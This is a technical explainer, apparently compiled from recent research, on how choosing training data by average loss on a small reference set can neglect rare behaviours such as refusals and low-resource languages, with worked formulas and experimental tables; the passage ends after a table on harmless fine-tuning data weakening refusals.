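# Average-loss data optimization and the neglect of rare safety-relevant behaviors

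## What does it mean to choose training data by average loss?

A language model learns by predicting text, and what it learns depends on which text its developers give it. Developers rarely use everything they have collected, because large collections contain duplicates, junk and far more material on some subjects than on others, and training on all of it costs money. Choosing which examples to keep is called data selection. One common method is to estimate which data most improve the model's average score on a small set of held-out examples. If those examples are mostly about mathematics, code and general knowledge, what happens to safety-relevant behaviors that seldom or never appear among them, such as declining to help with a crime or telling a user that he is wrong?

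The score is usually a loss, which measures how badly the model predicted something. For a language model, the loss on a token (a word or piece of a word) is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. A probability of 0.5 means a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 means a loss of about 0.11. The loss on an example is typically the mean over the tokens of its answer. Average loss is the mean over all the examples in a set, weighted equally unless stated otherwise.

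Developers select data at two main stages. In pretraining, they train the model on a huge body of mostly ordinary text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they continue training it on example prompts paired with the responses they want. A text predictor starts to behave like an assistant during SFT, and the examples reflect implicit choices about when to refuse, how confident to sound and whether to contradict the user.

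### Pool, budget and reference set

Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, give a clean statement of the problem. The developer has a candidate pool, meaning the examples on offer, and a budget, meaning the share of the pool or the number of tokens that selection may keep. The goal is the subset S of size B that leaves the trained model with the lowest loss on some target task. Because the task itself is out of reach during selection, a sample of M examples q₁ … q_M stands in for it:

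choose S, with |S| = B, to minimize (1/M) · Σⱼ ℓ(θ(S); qⱼ)

θ(S) is the model's parameters after training on S, and ℓ is the loss on one example. The sample is the reference set, which other papers call a validation set or target set, and Nayak and colleagues call a query set. *ZOIF* (2026) keeps the examples that guide selection separate from a test set that stays unseen until the end, so that overfitting to the guiding examples does not raise the final score.

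The factor 1/M makes the loss an average, so every reference example has the same weight, regardless of its subject or how much harm a failure on it would cause. A group is any set of examples that share a behavior, language, task or topic. Its group share is the fraction of the pool or of the reference set that belongs to it.

Choosing a reference set is easy for a single target task. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *DATE-LM* that the choice is much less clear when the goal is general ability.

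The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its models and their training data, chose the pretraining mixture for its Olmo 3 models by predicted average loss. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the team trained many models of 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture of sources and topics. For each task in an evaluation suite, it fitted a regression that predicts loss from the mixture. It then chose the mixture with the lowest predicted average, within limits on how often any source could repeat. The average was over tasks rather than single examples. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in full, with a suite of 52 tasks in mathematics, code and commonsense question answering.

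The chosen mixture shifted web text sharply toward science and software. In a trial with one-billion-parameter models, it lowered the loss by an average of 0.056 bits per byte (a loss adjusted for the length of the answer), while 13 of 54 tasks got slightly worse, none by more than 0.035. The mixture depended heavily on the suite, and it changed to match when the team used suites that stressed question answering, mathematics or coding. Refusal and honesty under pressure don't belong to any of these categories. This is less concerning because developers teach refusals mainly after pretraining, but the same kind of optimization exists for fine-tuning data too.

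### How one example gets its score

There are too many possible subsets to try them all. Training small trial models works for comparing a few dozen topics, but not hundreds of thousands of separate examples. The usual shortcut is to give each example an influence score, which estimates how much training on that example would lower the loss on the reference set.

Start with the parameters θ, the adjustable numbers inside the model. For candidate example i, the gradient gᵢ is a list with one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss on that example would rise if the parameter rose. Training therefore steps the other way:

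θ′ = θ − η · gᵢ

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Now let L be the average loss on the reference set and G its gradient, which is simply the mean of the gradients of the M reference examples. For a small step, a straight-line approximation (a first-order Taylor expansion) gives the change in L:

L(θ′) − L(θ) ≈ ⟨G, θ′ − θ⟩ = −η · ⟨gᵢ, G⟩

The angle brackets mean the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. If the result is positive, a step that helps with example i also helps, on average, with the reference set.

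Suppose a model has two parameters, the reference loss has gradient G = (1, 2), and the learning rate is η = 0.01. A candidate with gradient (3, 1) has an inner product of 5 with G, so training on it should lower the reference loss by about 0.05. A candidate with gradient (−1, −1) has an inner product of −3, so training on it should raise the loss by about 0.03. A candidate with gradient (2, −1) would score zero whether it was a duplicate of a useless example or the only refusal in the pool.

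### LESS, GREATS and their successors

An earlier method called TracIn used this formula to find mislabeled training examples, and *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to select fine-tuning data for assistants. *LESS* first trains the model briefly on a random 5% of the pool and saves a checkpoint after each of four passes, because gradients from the untuned model led to worse choices. At each checkpoint, it computes a compressed gradient of 8,192 numbers for every candidate. It replaces the plain gradient step in the formula with the update that Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, would make. It also replaces the inner product with cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the vectors, because short answers have larger gradients and would otherwise be favored over long ones.

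LESS averages the gradients within each subtask of the reference set, scores a candidate example against each of those averages, and keeps the candidate's best score. This should protect a small subtask better than a single average over the whole set would, although Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, still measured an imbalance between tasks. Xia and colleagues used LESS to select the top 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples. On TyDiQA, a question-answering test in nine languages, a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 56.2 after training on that selection, compared with 52.7 after training on a random 5% and 54.0 after training on the whole pool. The reference set for this result had nine examples, one per language.

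LESS chooses once, before the main training run. Wang, Wu and colleagues, in *GREATS* (2024), choose again at every step: the model receives a batch of examples and trains on only half of it. Their score starts from the one-step formula and subtracts a correction for redundancy:

η · ⟨gᵢ, G⟩ − η² · ⟨gᵢ, sum of the gradients already picked from the batch⟩

A near copy of an example already in the selection therefore loses value. This fixes a weakness that Xia and colleagues acknowledge in LESS, which counts two duplicates at full value each. The exact correction includes a matrix of second derivatives, which GREATS replaces with the identity matrix to save computation. With reference sets of 16 examples or fewer, GREATS raised accuracy on nine subjects of the exam benchmark MMLU from 50.4% to 54.2%, at nearly the speed of ordinary training.

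Much later work builds on both methods. *OPUS* (2026) applies the GREATS technique to pretraining. *Minibatch Selection for Language Models via Partition Matroid Constrained Gradient Matching* (Agrawal, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) adds a limit for each domain and recovers the GREATS rule as a special case. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues, 2026) sums a candidate's influence over all reference examples, which ranks candidates exactly as the average would, and then penalizes redundancy. It selects only 0.5% of the pool, or 1,350 of 270,000 examples, so whatever the scores leave out is very likely to be missing from the selected data.

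Researchers still disagree about how well influence scores work. Of the similarity measures Nayak and colleagues tested, only gradient-based similarity reliably predicted loss on the reference set. But in one comparison, a simple text-similarity measure picked data that gave better results on four of five tasks, despite a much higher reference loss, and random subsets often kept up with the popular methods as budgets grew. In tests by Jiao and colleagues, LESS scored 60.0 on MMLU, against 60.2 for random selection, and used eleven times as much compute. A low loss on the reference examples therefore does not guarantee good performance on the task they came from, and there is even less reason to expect it to guarantee anything about a behavior that the examples don't include.

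### Selectors without a reference set

Many selectors never compute ⟨gᵢ, G⟩. A high-loss selector keeps the examples that the current model predicts worst, on the theory that the model can learn the most from them, though Wang and colleagues warn that these examples may be corrupt. A quality selector ranks examples using an outside judge, often another language model, or using rules for clarity and completeness. A diversity selector chooses examples from across the topics in the pool.

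LOOM, the method introduced in *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026), is a borderline case. It needs no held-out data because it scores each candidate by how well its gradient agrees with those of the other examples in its batch. A group's share of the pool therefore affects both how often its examples are sampled and how they score. A lone refusal in a batch of algebra problems, for example, would presumably score low because few of the other gradients would agree with its own. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, LOOM averaged 56.5 over four tasks, against 54.6 for GREATS and 54.2 for training on the full batch.

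The distinction matters because the most direct measurements of refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false premise or stated opinion instead of correcting it) come from tests of the second kind of selector. In *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026) compare random, high-loss, quality and diversity selection. They treat influence-style selectors as belonging to these families and do not test one separately.

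There is a fair argument for that grouping. Any selector, whether LESS or a quality judge, assigns weights to the examples in the pool. When those weights correlate with some attribute of the examples, such as their length or the presence of refusal wording, the training mix shifts toward or away from that attribute. But the direction and size of the shift can differ between selectors. For example, a judge that favors careful, polished answers may select refusals that selection against a mathematics reference set would leave out. High-loss, quality and diversity selectors are therefore proxies, and results about them are only indirect evidence about optimization against a reference set.

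### Three meanings of "rare"

A behavior can be rare in the pool. To test toxicity filters, Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless ones. If a pool held 100 good refusals in a similar proportion, a random 5% selection would keep about five, and a selector that scored the refusals slightly below average might keep none.

Rarity in the reference set, by contrast, changes the score itself. If one reference example in a hundred is a refusal, its gradient supplies one hundredth of G. If there are none, refusal has no direct effect on any candidate's score, even if the pool is full of refusals. The selector may still keep some of them, but only because their gradients happen to align with those of the reference tasks. The seven benchmarks that Dai and colleagues used as targets cover coding, mathematics, logic, knowledge and instruction following, and none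 requires a model to refuse a request or maintain its position when challenged.

Finally, users may trigger a behavior only rarely. Few people ask a chatbot for help with a weapon, but one bad answer could do more harm than many slightly better summaries do good. Even a reference set that exactly matched real use would weight such requests by how often they occur, not by how much harm a bad answer could do.

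Something can be rare in one of these senses but not in another. A low-resource language, one with little text available for training, is rare in the pool almost by definition, yet its speakers may use it in every request. Each language made up one ninth of LESS's nine-example reference set, almost certainly far more than most of them made up in the pool. Sometimes rare data is removed before any scoring. The Olmo 3 team removed non-English documents from its collection of scientific PDFs, so no later weighting could restore them.

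Refusals, honesty under pressure and low-resource languages make good test cases because an ordinary capability suite may not include them, and researchers can measure each one separately from the average. They can measure how often a model declines harmful requests, how often it gives in to a false premise, and how well it answers in Bengali.

Influence scoring can still improve truthfulness when a developer puts truthfulness in the reference set. Xia and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, as a target, and training on the selected 5% of the data produced a better score than training on the full pool. No user pressures the model in that test, so the result is weak evidence about behavior under pressure. When a behavior is absent from the reference set, the formula gives no reason to expect it to improve, which is neglect. Damage, meaning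 that the behavior ends up worse than before training, occurs only if the selected examples push against it.

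## Why can the average improve while a rare behavior gets worse?

A selector can pick examples that make a model less likely to refuse, even when the reference set contains some refusals. This happens whenever small gains on the other reference examples add up to more than the harm to the refusals. Splitting the average by group shows how small those gains can be.

### Splitting the average by group

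Let wₖ be group k's share of the reference set, and let Lₖ be the average loss within that group. The average loss over the whole set is then

L = Σₖ wₖ · Lₖ

The gradient splits the same way, into one gradient Gₖ per group, and so does the score of candidate i:

η · ⟨gᵢ, G⟩ = Σₖ wₖ · η · ⟨gᵢ, Gₖ⟩

Each term on the right is the estimated amount by which the candidate lowers one group's loss, multiplied by that group's share. A negative term means the candidate is estimated to raise that group's loss. The selector ranks candidates only by the total, so a candidate that harms one group can still rank highly if it helps other groups enough.

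Suppose refusals make up 1% of the reference set, and the budget has room for only one of two candidate examples. Candidate A, perhaps a detailed and compliant answer to a dubious request, lowers the loss on ordinary examples by 0.010 and raises the loss on refusals by 0.50. Candidate B, a well-written refusal, lowers the loss on refusals by 0.30 and doesn't change the loss on ordinary examples.

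A: 0.99 × 0.010 − 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.0049

B: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.0030

The selector keeps A. It would choose B instead if refusals made up more than about 1.2% of the reference set. In a set of 100 examples, replacing one ordinary example with a second refusal would be enough, and A's score would then fall just below zero. With no refusals in the set, A scores 0.010 and B scores zero.

These numbers are invented, and a single real example moves the loss far less, but the choice between A and B depends only on the ratios. The selector picks A whenever the refusal share is below a / (a + b + d), where a is A's gain on ordinary examples, b is B's gain on refusals, and d is the damage A does to refusals.

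LESS ranks each candidate by its best subtask score, so it would easily select B if refusals were a subtask of their own. But a candidate's worst score doesn't affect its rank, so the damage A does wouldn't count against it, and A might be selected too. Scores for different tasks can also be on different scales, a problem that Dai and colleagues set out to correct.

A rare group's effect on the total gradient also depends on how large its own gradients are. *The Average Patient Fallacy* (2025), a paper on medical models, gives an upper bound on the gradient contribution of patients with a rare condition, roughly in proportion to their numbers. The bound holds only if a typical rare case has no larger a gradient than a typical common one. Models often have larger gradients on cases they handle badly, which partly offsets a neglected group's small size.

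All of this assumes that someone knows what the groups are. *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (2026) writes the total loss as a minority part plus a majority part, but notes that the split is usually unknown and that the same dataset can be split in many ways. A developer who tracks the loss by language, for example, could miss a decline in refusals.

The formula also describes one small step, while a selector chooses thousands of examples at once and in effect adds up their scores, which can give poor results. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), an eight-billion-parameter Llama model did worse on most of seven tasks when fine-tuned on the examples with the highest first-order scores than when fine-tuned on random examples. The group formula is therefore better at explaining the direction of the selector's bias than at predicting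 the final loss.

### When the reference set misses the group

A group's share of a small reference set depends partly on luck. If refusals make up 1% of the data and a developer draws 100 reference examples at random, there is a 37% chance that none of them are refusals. *Feature Normalization under Finite Training Budgets* (2026) reports the same problem in simulations where a rare group made up 0.5% of the data. Of 4,096 validation sets with 128 rows each, 2,206 contained no example of the group. With 512 rows the number fell to 326, and with 2,048 rows it fell to zero. Choosing settings on the smallest sets reversed the comparison between the two methods the paper studied.

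Even when the data includes the rare group, a handful of examples gives a noisy estimate of its loss. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) includes a constructed test in which one candidate solution has the lower total loss and another has the lower worst-group loss. Tuning for the worst group helped that group with 26,000 training points, but with 260 it could leave the group worse off than tuning for total loss did.

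Data selection also has a theoretical limit. In *Towards Faithful Data Selection*, Inane, Haghifam and colleagues (2026) consider selecting less than a third of a pool of n examples with the help of a reference set of v examples. For any selector and any learning method, they construct a problem on which the expected error is at least a constant times n/(n + v), even though some method could learn the problem well from the right subset. Their construction has about as many rare subpopulations as training examples. Only some of these matter at test time, and most of those never show up in the data in a way that identifies them, so the selector cannot tell which examples to keep. Driving the error to zero would take a reference set far larger than the pool, whereas the one LESS used was a tiny fraction of its pool. The constant in the bound is at most about 0.00002, so the theorem proves that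 the error cannot be ruled out but gives little indication of how large it is in practice.

Selectors that use no reference set can also lose rare groups. *Non-Uniform Class-Wise Coreset Selection for Vision Model Fine-tuning* (2025) removed the hardest images from a collection in which some classes were much rarer than others, and the rare classes lost a disproportionately large share of their images.

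### Why a model may not learn rare data it is given

A model can fail to learn a group of examples even when data selection keeps them. Training also minimizes an average loss, which weights each group by its share of the training data. A small weight mostly slows learning if the model has enough capacity to fit every group. Otherwise the groups compete for capacity, and fitting one better can mean fitting another worse.

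Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, compare this to packing a knapsack, where the best strategy is to fill the limited space with whatever has the most value per unit. They imagine a model that can store M bits of information, trained on a mixture of web text and biographies. Let r be the biographies' share of the mixture, and let p be how often each fact comes up within them. Spending one more bit on the biographies lowers the average loss by

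r · p

If the loss on web text falls with capacity as A · M^(−α), where A and α are constants, then spending the bit on web text lowers the average loss by

(1 − r) · A · α · M^(−α−1)

As long as the second quantity is larger, every bit of the model's capacity is best used for web text, and the model learns none of the biographies. This can happen even if the model has enough capacity to store all of them. For a small r, the share at which the biographies become worth learning is proportional to 1/(p · M^(α+1)), so this threshold falls quickly as models grow.

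To test this, Gu and colleagues generated biographies of invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They mixed 320,000 of them with educational web text and trained models of 70 million parameters on 32 billion tokens. Then they gave each model the start of a sentence about a person and checked whether it completed the fact exactly. The average results over three runs were:

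| Biographies' share of training data | 10% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts recalled | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 7.3% | 27.5% | 40.4% | 58.1% |

So biographies could make up a quarter of a model's training data and the model could still recall almost none of them. To test whether longer training would help, Gu and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter model at a 20% share for sixteen times as long. Recall stayed near zero even after the model had been trained on each biography about 3,000 times.

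Larger models showed similar jumps. A 410-million-parameter model with four times as many biographies recalled almost none of them at a 30% share and about 80% at a 40% share. When the researchers varied how often individual biographies appeared, the frequency needed for learning was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.15, close to the predicted exponent of 1.28. At the measured rate, a model ten times larger can learn facts about fourteen times rarer.

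The theory suggests two remedies, both of which make each fact more frequent without giving the biographies a larger share of the training data. One is to discard some of the biographies. The 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from the full set, but when it trained on 56% of the biographies, it recalled about 40% of all the facts. At 62.5%, recall fell to near zero. The other remedy is to restate facts compactly. Gu and colleagues added short strings to real Wikipedia biographies, each containing only a name, birth date and occupation. When the strings had 10% as many tokens as the original biographies, the model learned four times as many facts, and at 30% it learned twenty times as many.

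Trial models like the 30-million-parameter ones that the Olmo 3 team used to choose its mixture may be too small to learn anything from a rare source that a larger model would use well. The regression would then show no benefit from including that source. This is only an inference from Gu and colleagues' results, and the Olmo team did not test it.

The jumps were this sharp partly because the biographies were so uniform. Real sources mix easy and hard material, and Gu and colleagues expect the thresholds to blur. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, offer a smoother account. They assume that all domains share common skills, such as basic grammar, and that each also has specialized skills of its own, a few of them frequent and most of them rare. The domains compete for capacity only over the specialized skills. A domain with a small share can then still get its most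 frequent skills learned, while its rarer ones lose out. For domain i, the predicted loss is

Lᵢ ≈ cᵢ · xᵢ^(−bᵢ) + Aᵢ · (D · hᵢ)^(−aᵢ) + Eᵢ

Here xᵢ is the capacity the domain gets, D is the total amount of training data, hᵢ is the domain's share of that data, and the other letters are constants. The first term is the loss from material the model has no capacity for, and the second is the loss from material it has seen too rarely to learn well. The formula was fitted to 64 one-billion-parameter models trained on different mixtures of 17 domains. On mixtures held out from the fit, its average error was 1.5%, compared with 2.2% for the best earlier law.

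Their theory also has a consequence for reference sets. In its simplest version, which omits the second term, the best training mixture is identical to the target mixture. Adding the second term shifts data toward domains that are harder to learn, which could help a rare group, but not one with zero weight in the target, however hard that group is to learn.

### Does a refusal need much capacity?

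The biographies contain 1.6 million facts, and knowing one doesn't help in guessing another. Languages also take up a lot of a model's capacity, since each has its own vocabulary and much of its own grammar. In *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026), a fixed-size model learned to rewrite nonstandard spellings in several languages. Performance peaked at a small number of languages and had fallen by about 40% at twelve languages, even though the total training data grew with every language added.

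Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on 30 languages. When they held the total at 100 billion tokens, raising the English share above about 40% increased the loss in the other languages. When they held the other languages at 90 billion tokens and added English on top, English could reach 60% of the data without hurting them. English did harm mainly by displacing data in the other languages. Data selection under a fixed budget resembles the first experiment, since keeping one example means leaving out another.

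There is much less to learn in a stock refusal, which is often the same sentence or two whatever the request. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured which directions in a model's parameter space most affect its refusals. The most important direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity, compared with 27% for answering science questions. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples had broken a model's refusals, ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back down to zero. The model had learned to refuse before, so this shows how few examples it can take to restore the behavior, which isn't quite the same as learning it from nothing.

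Gu and colleagues' thresholds are therefore a poor model for stock refusals. A system that stops refusing has probably not run out of capacity. The thresholds may apply better to the knowledge behind a good refusal, such as recognizing an obscure chemical precursor or a threat written in a language with little available text. Nobody has measured how much capacity this knowledge takes.

### Neglect without conflict

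If capacity does not explain why refusals suffer, training on ordinary data may directly weaken them. Researchers say two tasks conflict when their gradients point in opposing directions, so a step that helps one hurts the other. They usually measure this with cosine similarity, as in LESS, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposed) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same direction).

*PiKE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found little conflict between tasks' gradients in pretraining. In a one-billion-parameter model trained on six languages, the cosine between two languages' gradients seldom fell below −0.1. In a 750-million-parameter model trained on six kinds of English text, the cosine between gradients from different kinds was mostly positive. The paper's method, also called PiKE, uses this lack of conflict by shifting training toward the tasks with large gradients and little noise.

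An experiment in the PiKE paper shows how a group can lose without much conflict. It compares two one-billion-parameter models trained on English, Hindi and German, one with equal parts of each and one with PiKE setting the mix. With PiKE, average accuracy on a sentence-completion test was 28.7%, up from 27.5%. English rose from 28.1% to 33.0%, while German fell from 27.6% to 26.2%. Guessing would score 25%, so the German accuracies alone prove little, but German perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose sharply, from 9.29 to 13.87. Average perplexity also got worse, so the average accuracy improved but the average loss did not. PiKE presumably sampled less German, so the model learned it less well. This is neglect, because it can happen without training on the other languages interfering with German.

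Does the finding carry over to refusals? For a rare group, even a weak conflict can be enough to do damage. Suppose the group has share w of the training data, its gradient has cosine c with the gradient of everything else, and the two gradients are equally long. A training step then helps the group only if

w + (1 − w) · c > 0

The first term is the help the group gets from its own data, and the second is the effect of all the other data. With six languages in equal shares, a language whose cosine with the rest was −0.1 would still improve. At a 1% share, it would get worse, as would any group with a cosine below about −0.01. Li and colleagues prove a convergence guarantee with a similar limit. When one of two tasks makes up 1% of each batch, the guarantee holds only for cosines above about −0.02.

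*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the gradient of a user's fine-tuning data with the gradient of a set of refusals. The cosine between them was 0.02 on harmless data, which suggests that fine-tuning neglected refusals. It fell to −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and to −0.16 when all of it was. Average performance on the task barely reflected the damage. With 5% harmful data, the fine-tuned model reached 94.4% accuracy on its task and gave unsafe answers to 34.9% of harmful prompts. With 25% harmful data, accuracy was 94.0% and unsafe answers rose to 53.8%.

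Other work reports more conflict. *NeuronGuard* (2026) found that the user's task and the safety objective pulled in opposite directions in a large fraction of fine-tuning steps. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) argues that improving one language can degrade others because their gradients conflict. These findings may not contradict PiKE's, since the cosine can average near zero while being negative at many steps. But PiKE's result describes broad tasks with substantial shares during pretraining, so it gives little reassurance about refusals during fine-tuning.

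### Damage without conflict

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less safe even when the data's gradient does not oppose refusals. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 ordinary instruction examples, and unsafe answers to harmful prompts rose from 6.2% to about 76%. When they instead used the 100 examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data, unsafe answers still reached 52.7%, which suggests that gradient conflict is not the only cause. When they ranked the examples a second way, the low-conflict set did more damage than random examples in one of three models.

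The straight-line approximation behind influence scores helps to explain this. For a total change δ in the parameters, a better estimate of the change in refusal loss is

⟨Gₛ, δ⟩ + ½ · δᵀHₛδ

where Gₛ is the gradient of the refusal loss and Hₛ is its curvature, meaning how quickly the gradient itself changes. A model that already refuses well is near the bottom of a valley in refusal loss. Its refusal gradient is close to zero, so the first term almost vanishes for any training data. If the valley has steep walls in some direction, a step that way raises the loss anyway. An influence score contains only the first term and would rate such an example as neutral.

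Guo and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this explanation. During fine-tuning, the sharpest curvature in one part of the model's last layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions. The damage also depended heavily on the training method. When they used LoRA, a technique that restricts how the parameters can change, 2.4% of answers were unsafe after training on the same 100 examples. Full fine-tuning also cut the model's MMLU score from 68.6% to 55.0%. So the experiment shows that damage can occur without conflict, but it is not an example of refusals getting worse while the average improves.

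### When the average helps rare groups

Optimizing an average often helps rare groups too. A group gains from other data whenever ⟨gᵢ, Gₖ⟩ is positive for the examples the selector keeps, which is likely when the group relies on skills that the common data also train. These are what Dai and Zheng call shared skills, which every domain reinforces. For instance, rare arithmetic problems should benefit from other arithmetic.

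Foroutan and colleagues looked for this kind of transfer between languages. They trained models on groups of Slavic and Cyrillic-script languages and gave a growing share of the data to English, Russian or both. At first, the loss in the remaining languages barely changed, even though they had less data. English and Russian worked about equally well up to a 50% share, Russian did slightly better beyond 60%, and using both worked best. The loss eventually rose as the other languages' data ran short, so transfer could replace only some of a language's own text.

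It is hard to predict which groups will help each other. *Interference Matrix* (2025) measured how pairs of 83 languages affect each other in training and found that the effect is often asymmetric, so language A can hurt B more than B hurts A. Interference was related to whether two languages share a script, but not to whether they belong to the same family.

Refusals get only part of this benefit. Ordinary text can teach a model what a dangerous request looks like, but it doesn't teach the model to refuse. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the internal signal for refusing survived fine-tuning, but a stronger signal for complying overrode it. In one model, starting the answer with an apology cut unsafe answers from 85.7% to 34.9% without further training. The model could still recognize many of the harmful requests, but it needed training examples of refusing them.

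## Do data selectors change how often models refuse?

A selector can leave out the examples a model needs to learn refusals, or keep ordinary examples that weaken refusals the model has already learned. Zeng and colleagues tested different selectors and found that the choice changed refusal rates, but did not always lower them.

### One pool, four selectors

Zeng and colleagues used a pool of about 300,000 prompts with responses, drawn from open chat data, mathematics and coding exercises, and safety data that included refusals. Each selector chose a subset, on which they fine-tuned the same instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B model. They matched the subsets by tokens rather than by number of examples, so that choosing long answers didn't give a model extra training. They tested subsets of 1%, 5%, 10% and 25% of the pool and repeated each run with three random seeds.

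Besides random selection, they tested high-loss, quality and diversity selectors, and the quality criteria included compliance with policy. The researchers then measured how often each model declined harmful requests, and how often it declined harmless requests that merely touch on sensitive subjects, which is called over-refusal. These are the results at a 10% budget, with the gap between the two refusal rates in the last column:

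| Selector | Task score | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2% | 9.6% | 71.6 |
| Loss | 70.8 | 76.9% | 11.3% | 65.6 |
| Quality | 71.6 | 85.1% | 14.4% | 70.7 |
| Diversity | 69.4 | 82.3% | 10.4% | 71.9 |

Loss and quality selection came within 0.8 points of each other on the task score, but their harmful refusal rates differed by 8.2 points. A developer who compared only task scores would miss the difference in refusals.

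Quality selection raised the refusal rate on harmful requests, so data selection doesn't always reduce refusals. The ranking criteria may explain this, since a judge that gives high scores for complying with policy will probably score a polite refusal highly. But the refusal rate rose by 3.9 points on harmful requests and 4.8 points on harmless ones, so the model did not get better at telling them apart. Loss selection did worse than random selection on both harmful and harmless requests.

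This experiment is indirect evidence about selection by average loss, because none of the four selectors used a reference set. It also doesn't isolate the effect of rarity, because the researchers didn't vary the share of refusals in the pool and the paper doesn't report it. The paper compares the selectors only with random selection, not with the model before fine-tuning, so the 76.9% refusal rate could be a drop from the original model's rate or a smaller rise than random selection produced.

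### How solid are the differences?

Zeng and colleagues also combine eight measures of behavior, including the two refusal rates, into a single drift score. For each measure, they take the difference from random selection and divide it by σ, the standard deviation across random-selection runs with different seeds. The score is the square root of the sum of squares:

drift = √ Σⱼ ((selector's rateⱼ − random's rateⱼ) / σⱼ)²

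Loss selection has a drift score of 0.42. No single term can be larger than the total, so the 4.3-point fall in harmful refusals can be at most 0.42 standard deviations. The standard deviation would have to be at least 10 points, and a 4.3-point difference would be well within the noise. The same calculation for over-refusal under quality selection gives a standard deviation of at least 13 points, which is hard to believe because it is larger than the average over-refusal rate. The definition also allows for weights, but the paper describes them as a way to make safety measures count for more, which would make the implied standard deviations even larger. Perhaps the researchers computed the score on a different scale from the one they describe.

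The raw refusal rates are easier to interpret, but the results table gives the spread across seeds only for the task score. The paper treats a measure as changed when a 95% bootstrap interval over the seeds excludes zero. With three seeds, a simple bootstrap interval excludes zero whenever all three differences have the same sign, which would happen by chance a quarter of the time. The 8.2-point difference between loss and quality selection is therefore more reliable than either selector's smaller difference from random selection.

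The drift scores fell as the budget grew, from 0.57 at a 1% budget to 0.29 at 25% for loss selection. This trend is plausible whatever the scale, since a larger subset resembles the whole pool more closely. But the paper reports refusal rates only for the 10% budget, so the trend may not hold for refusals.

### More refusal wording, fewer refusals

According to Zeng and colleagues, the mix of selected data predicts which way behavior changes. They labeled the examples in the pool and compared how often each selector chose those with refusal wording. These examples were 1.47 times as common in the quality selector's data as in the pool, which fits the rise in refusals. They were also 1.25 times as common in the loss selector's data, yet the model trained on that data refused fewer harmful requests than the one trained on random data.

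The loss selector may have kept the wrong refusals. A model that already declines most harmful requests predicts standard refusals well, so they have a low loss. Refusals it wouldn't have given, such as refusals of harmless requests, have a high loss. Training on these would increase over-refusal without teaching the model much about harmful requests. A compliant answer to a harmful request would also have a high loss, and training on it would make the model refuse less. This would account for both changes, but the paper doesn't report which requests the selected refusals were for. Its refusal category also includes partial compliance, so some of the extra examples may have been partial answers to requests the model should have declined.

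Kim and Kim (2026) show in *Refuse without Refusal* that the wording of refusals can matter a lot even when their number stays fixed. They fine-tuned models on 1,024 general instructions and 256 harmful requests with safe responses. In one version, each safe response opened with a stock refusal and then explained the problem with the request. In another, they kept only the explanation.

An eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the first version complied with 2% of the harmful requests in each of two test sets. It answered only 39% and 41% of the questions in two other sets, which sound dangerous but are harmless. When trained on explanations alone, the model complied with 2% and 6% of the harmful requests and answered 71% and 60% of the harmless questions. Most of the drop in over-refusal had little to do with the number of safety examples.

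The refusal of harmless questions also did not depend entirely on refusal wording. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every explanation, the model answered only 44% and 46% of the harmless questions. A repeated opening seems to make the model react to superficial features of a request. In another test, they added the stock refusal only to safety examples whose request contained a particular word, about 51 of the 256. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%. That share stayed between 88% and 90% when they used any of four other words.

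Counting refusals in the selected data is therefore a poor way to predict how a model will behave. A developer would also need to know which requests the refusals answer and how repetitive they are.

### Harmless examples that weaken refusals

A selector can affect refusals even if the pool contains no safety data. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, used Dolly, a collection of 15,000 harmless instructions with responses. They ranked the examples by the length of their gradients, which measures how strongly an example pushes on the model's parameters. Then they fine-tuned two models on 3,000 examples chosen in three ways, and tested them on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests that received an unsafe answer:

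| Model | Before fine-tuning | Longest gradients | Random | Gradients near the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.1% | 18.4% | 12.7% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 15.1% | 9.8% | 4.9% |

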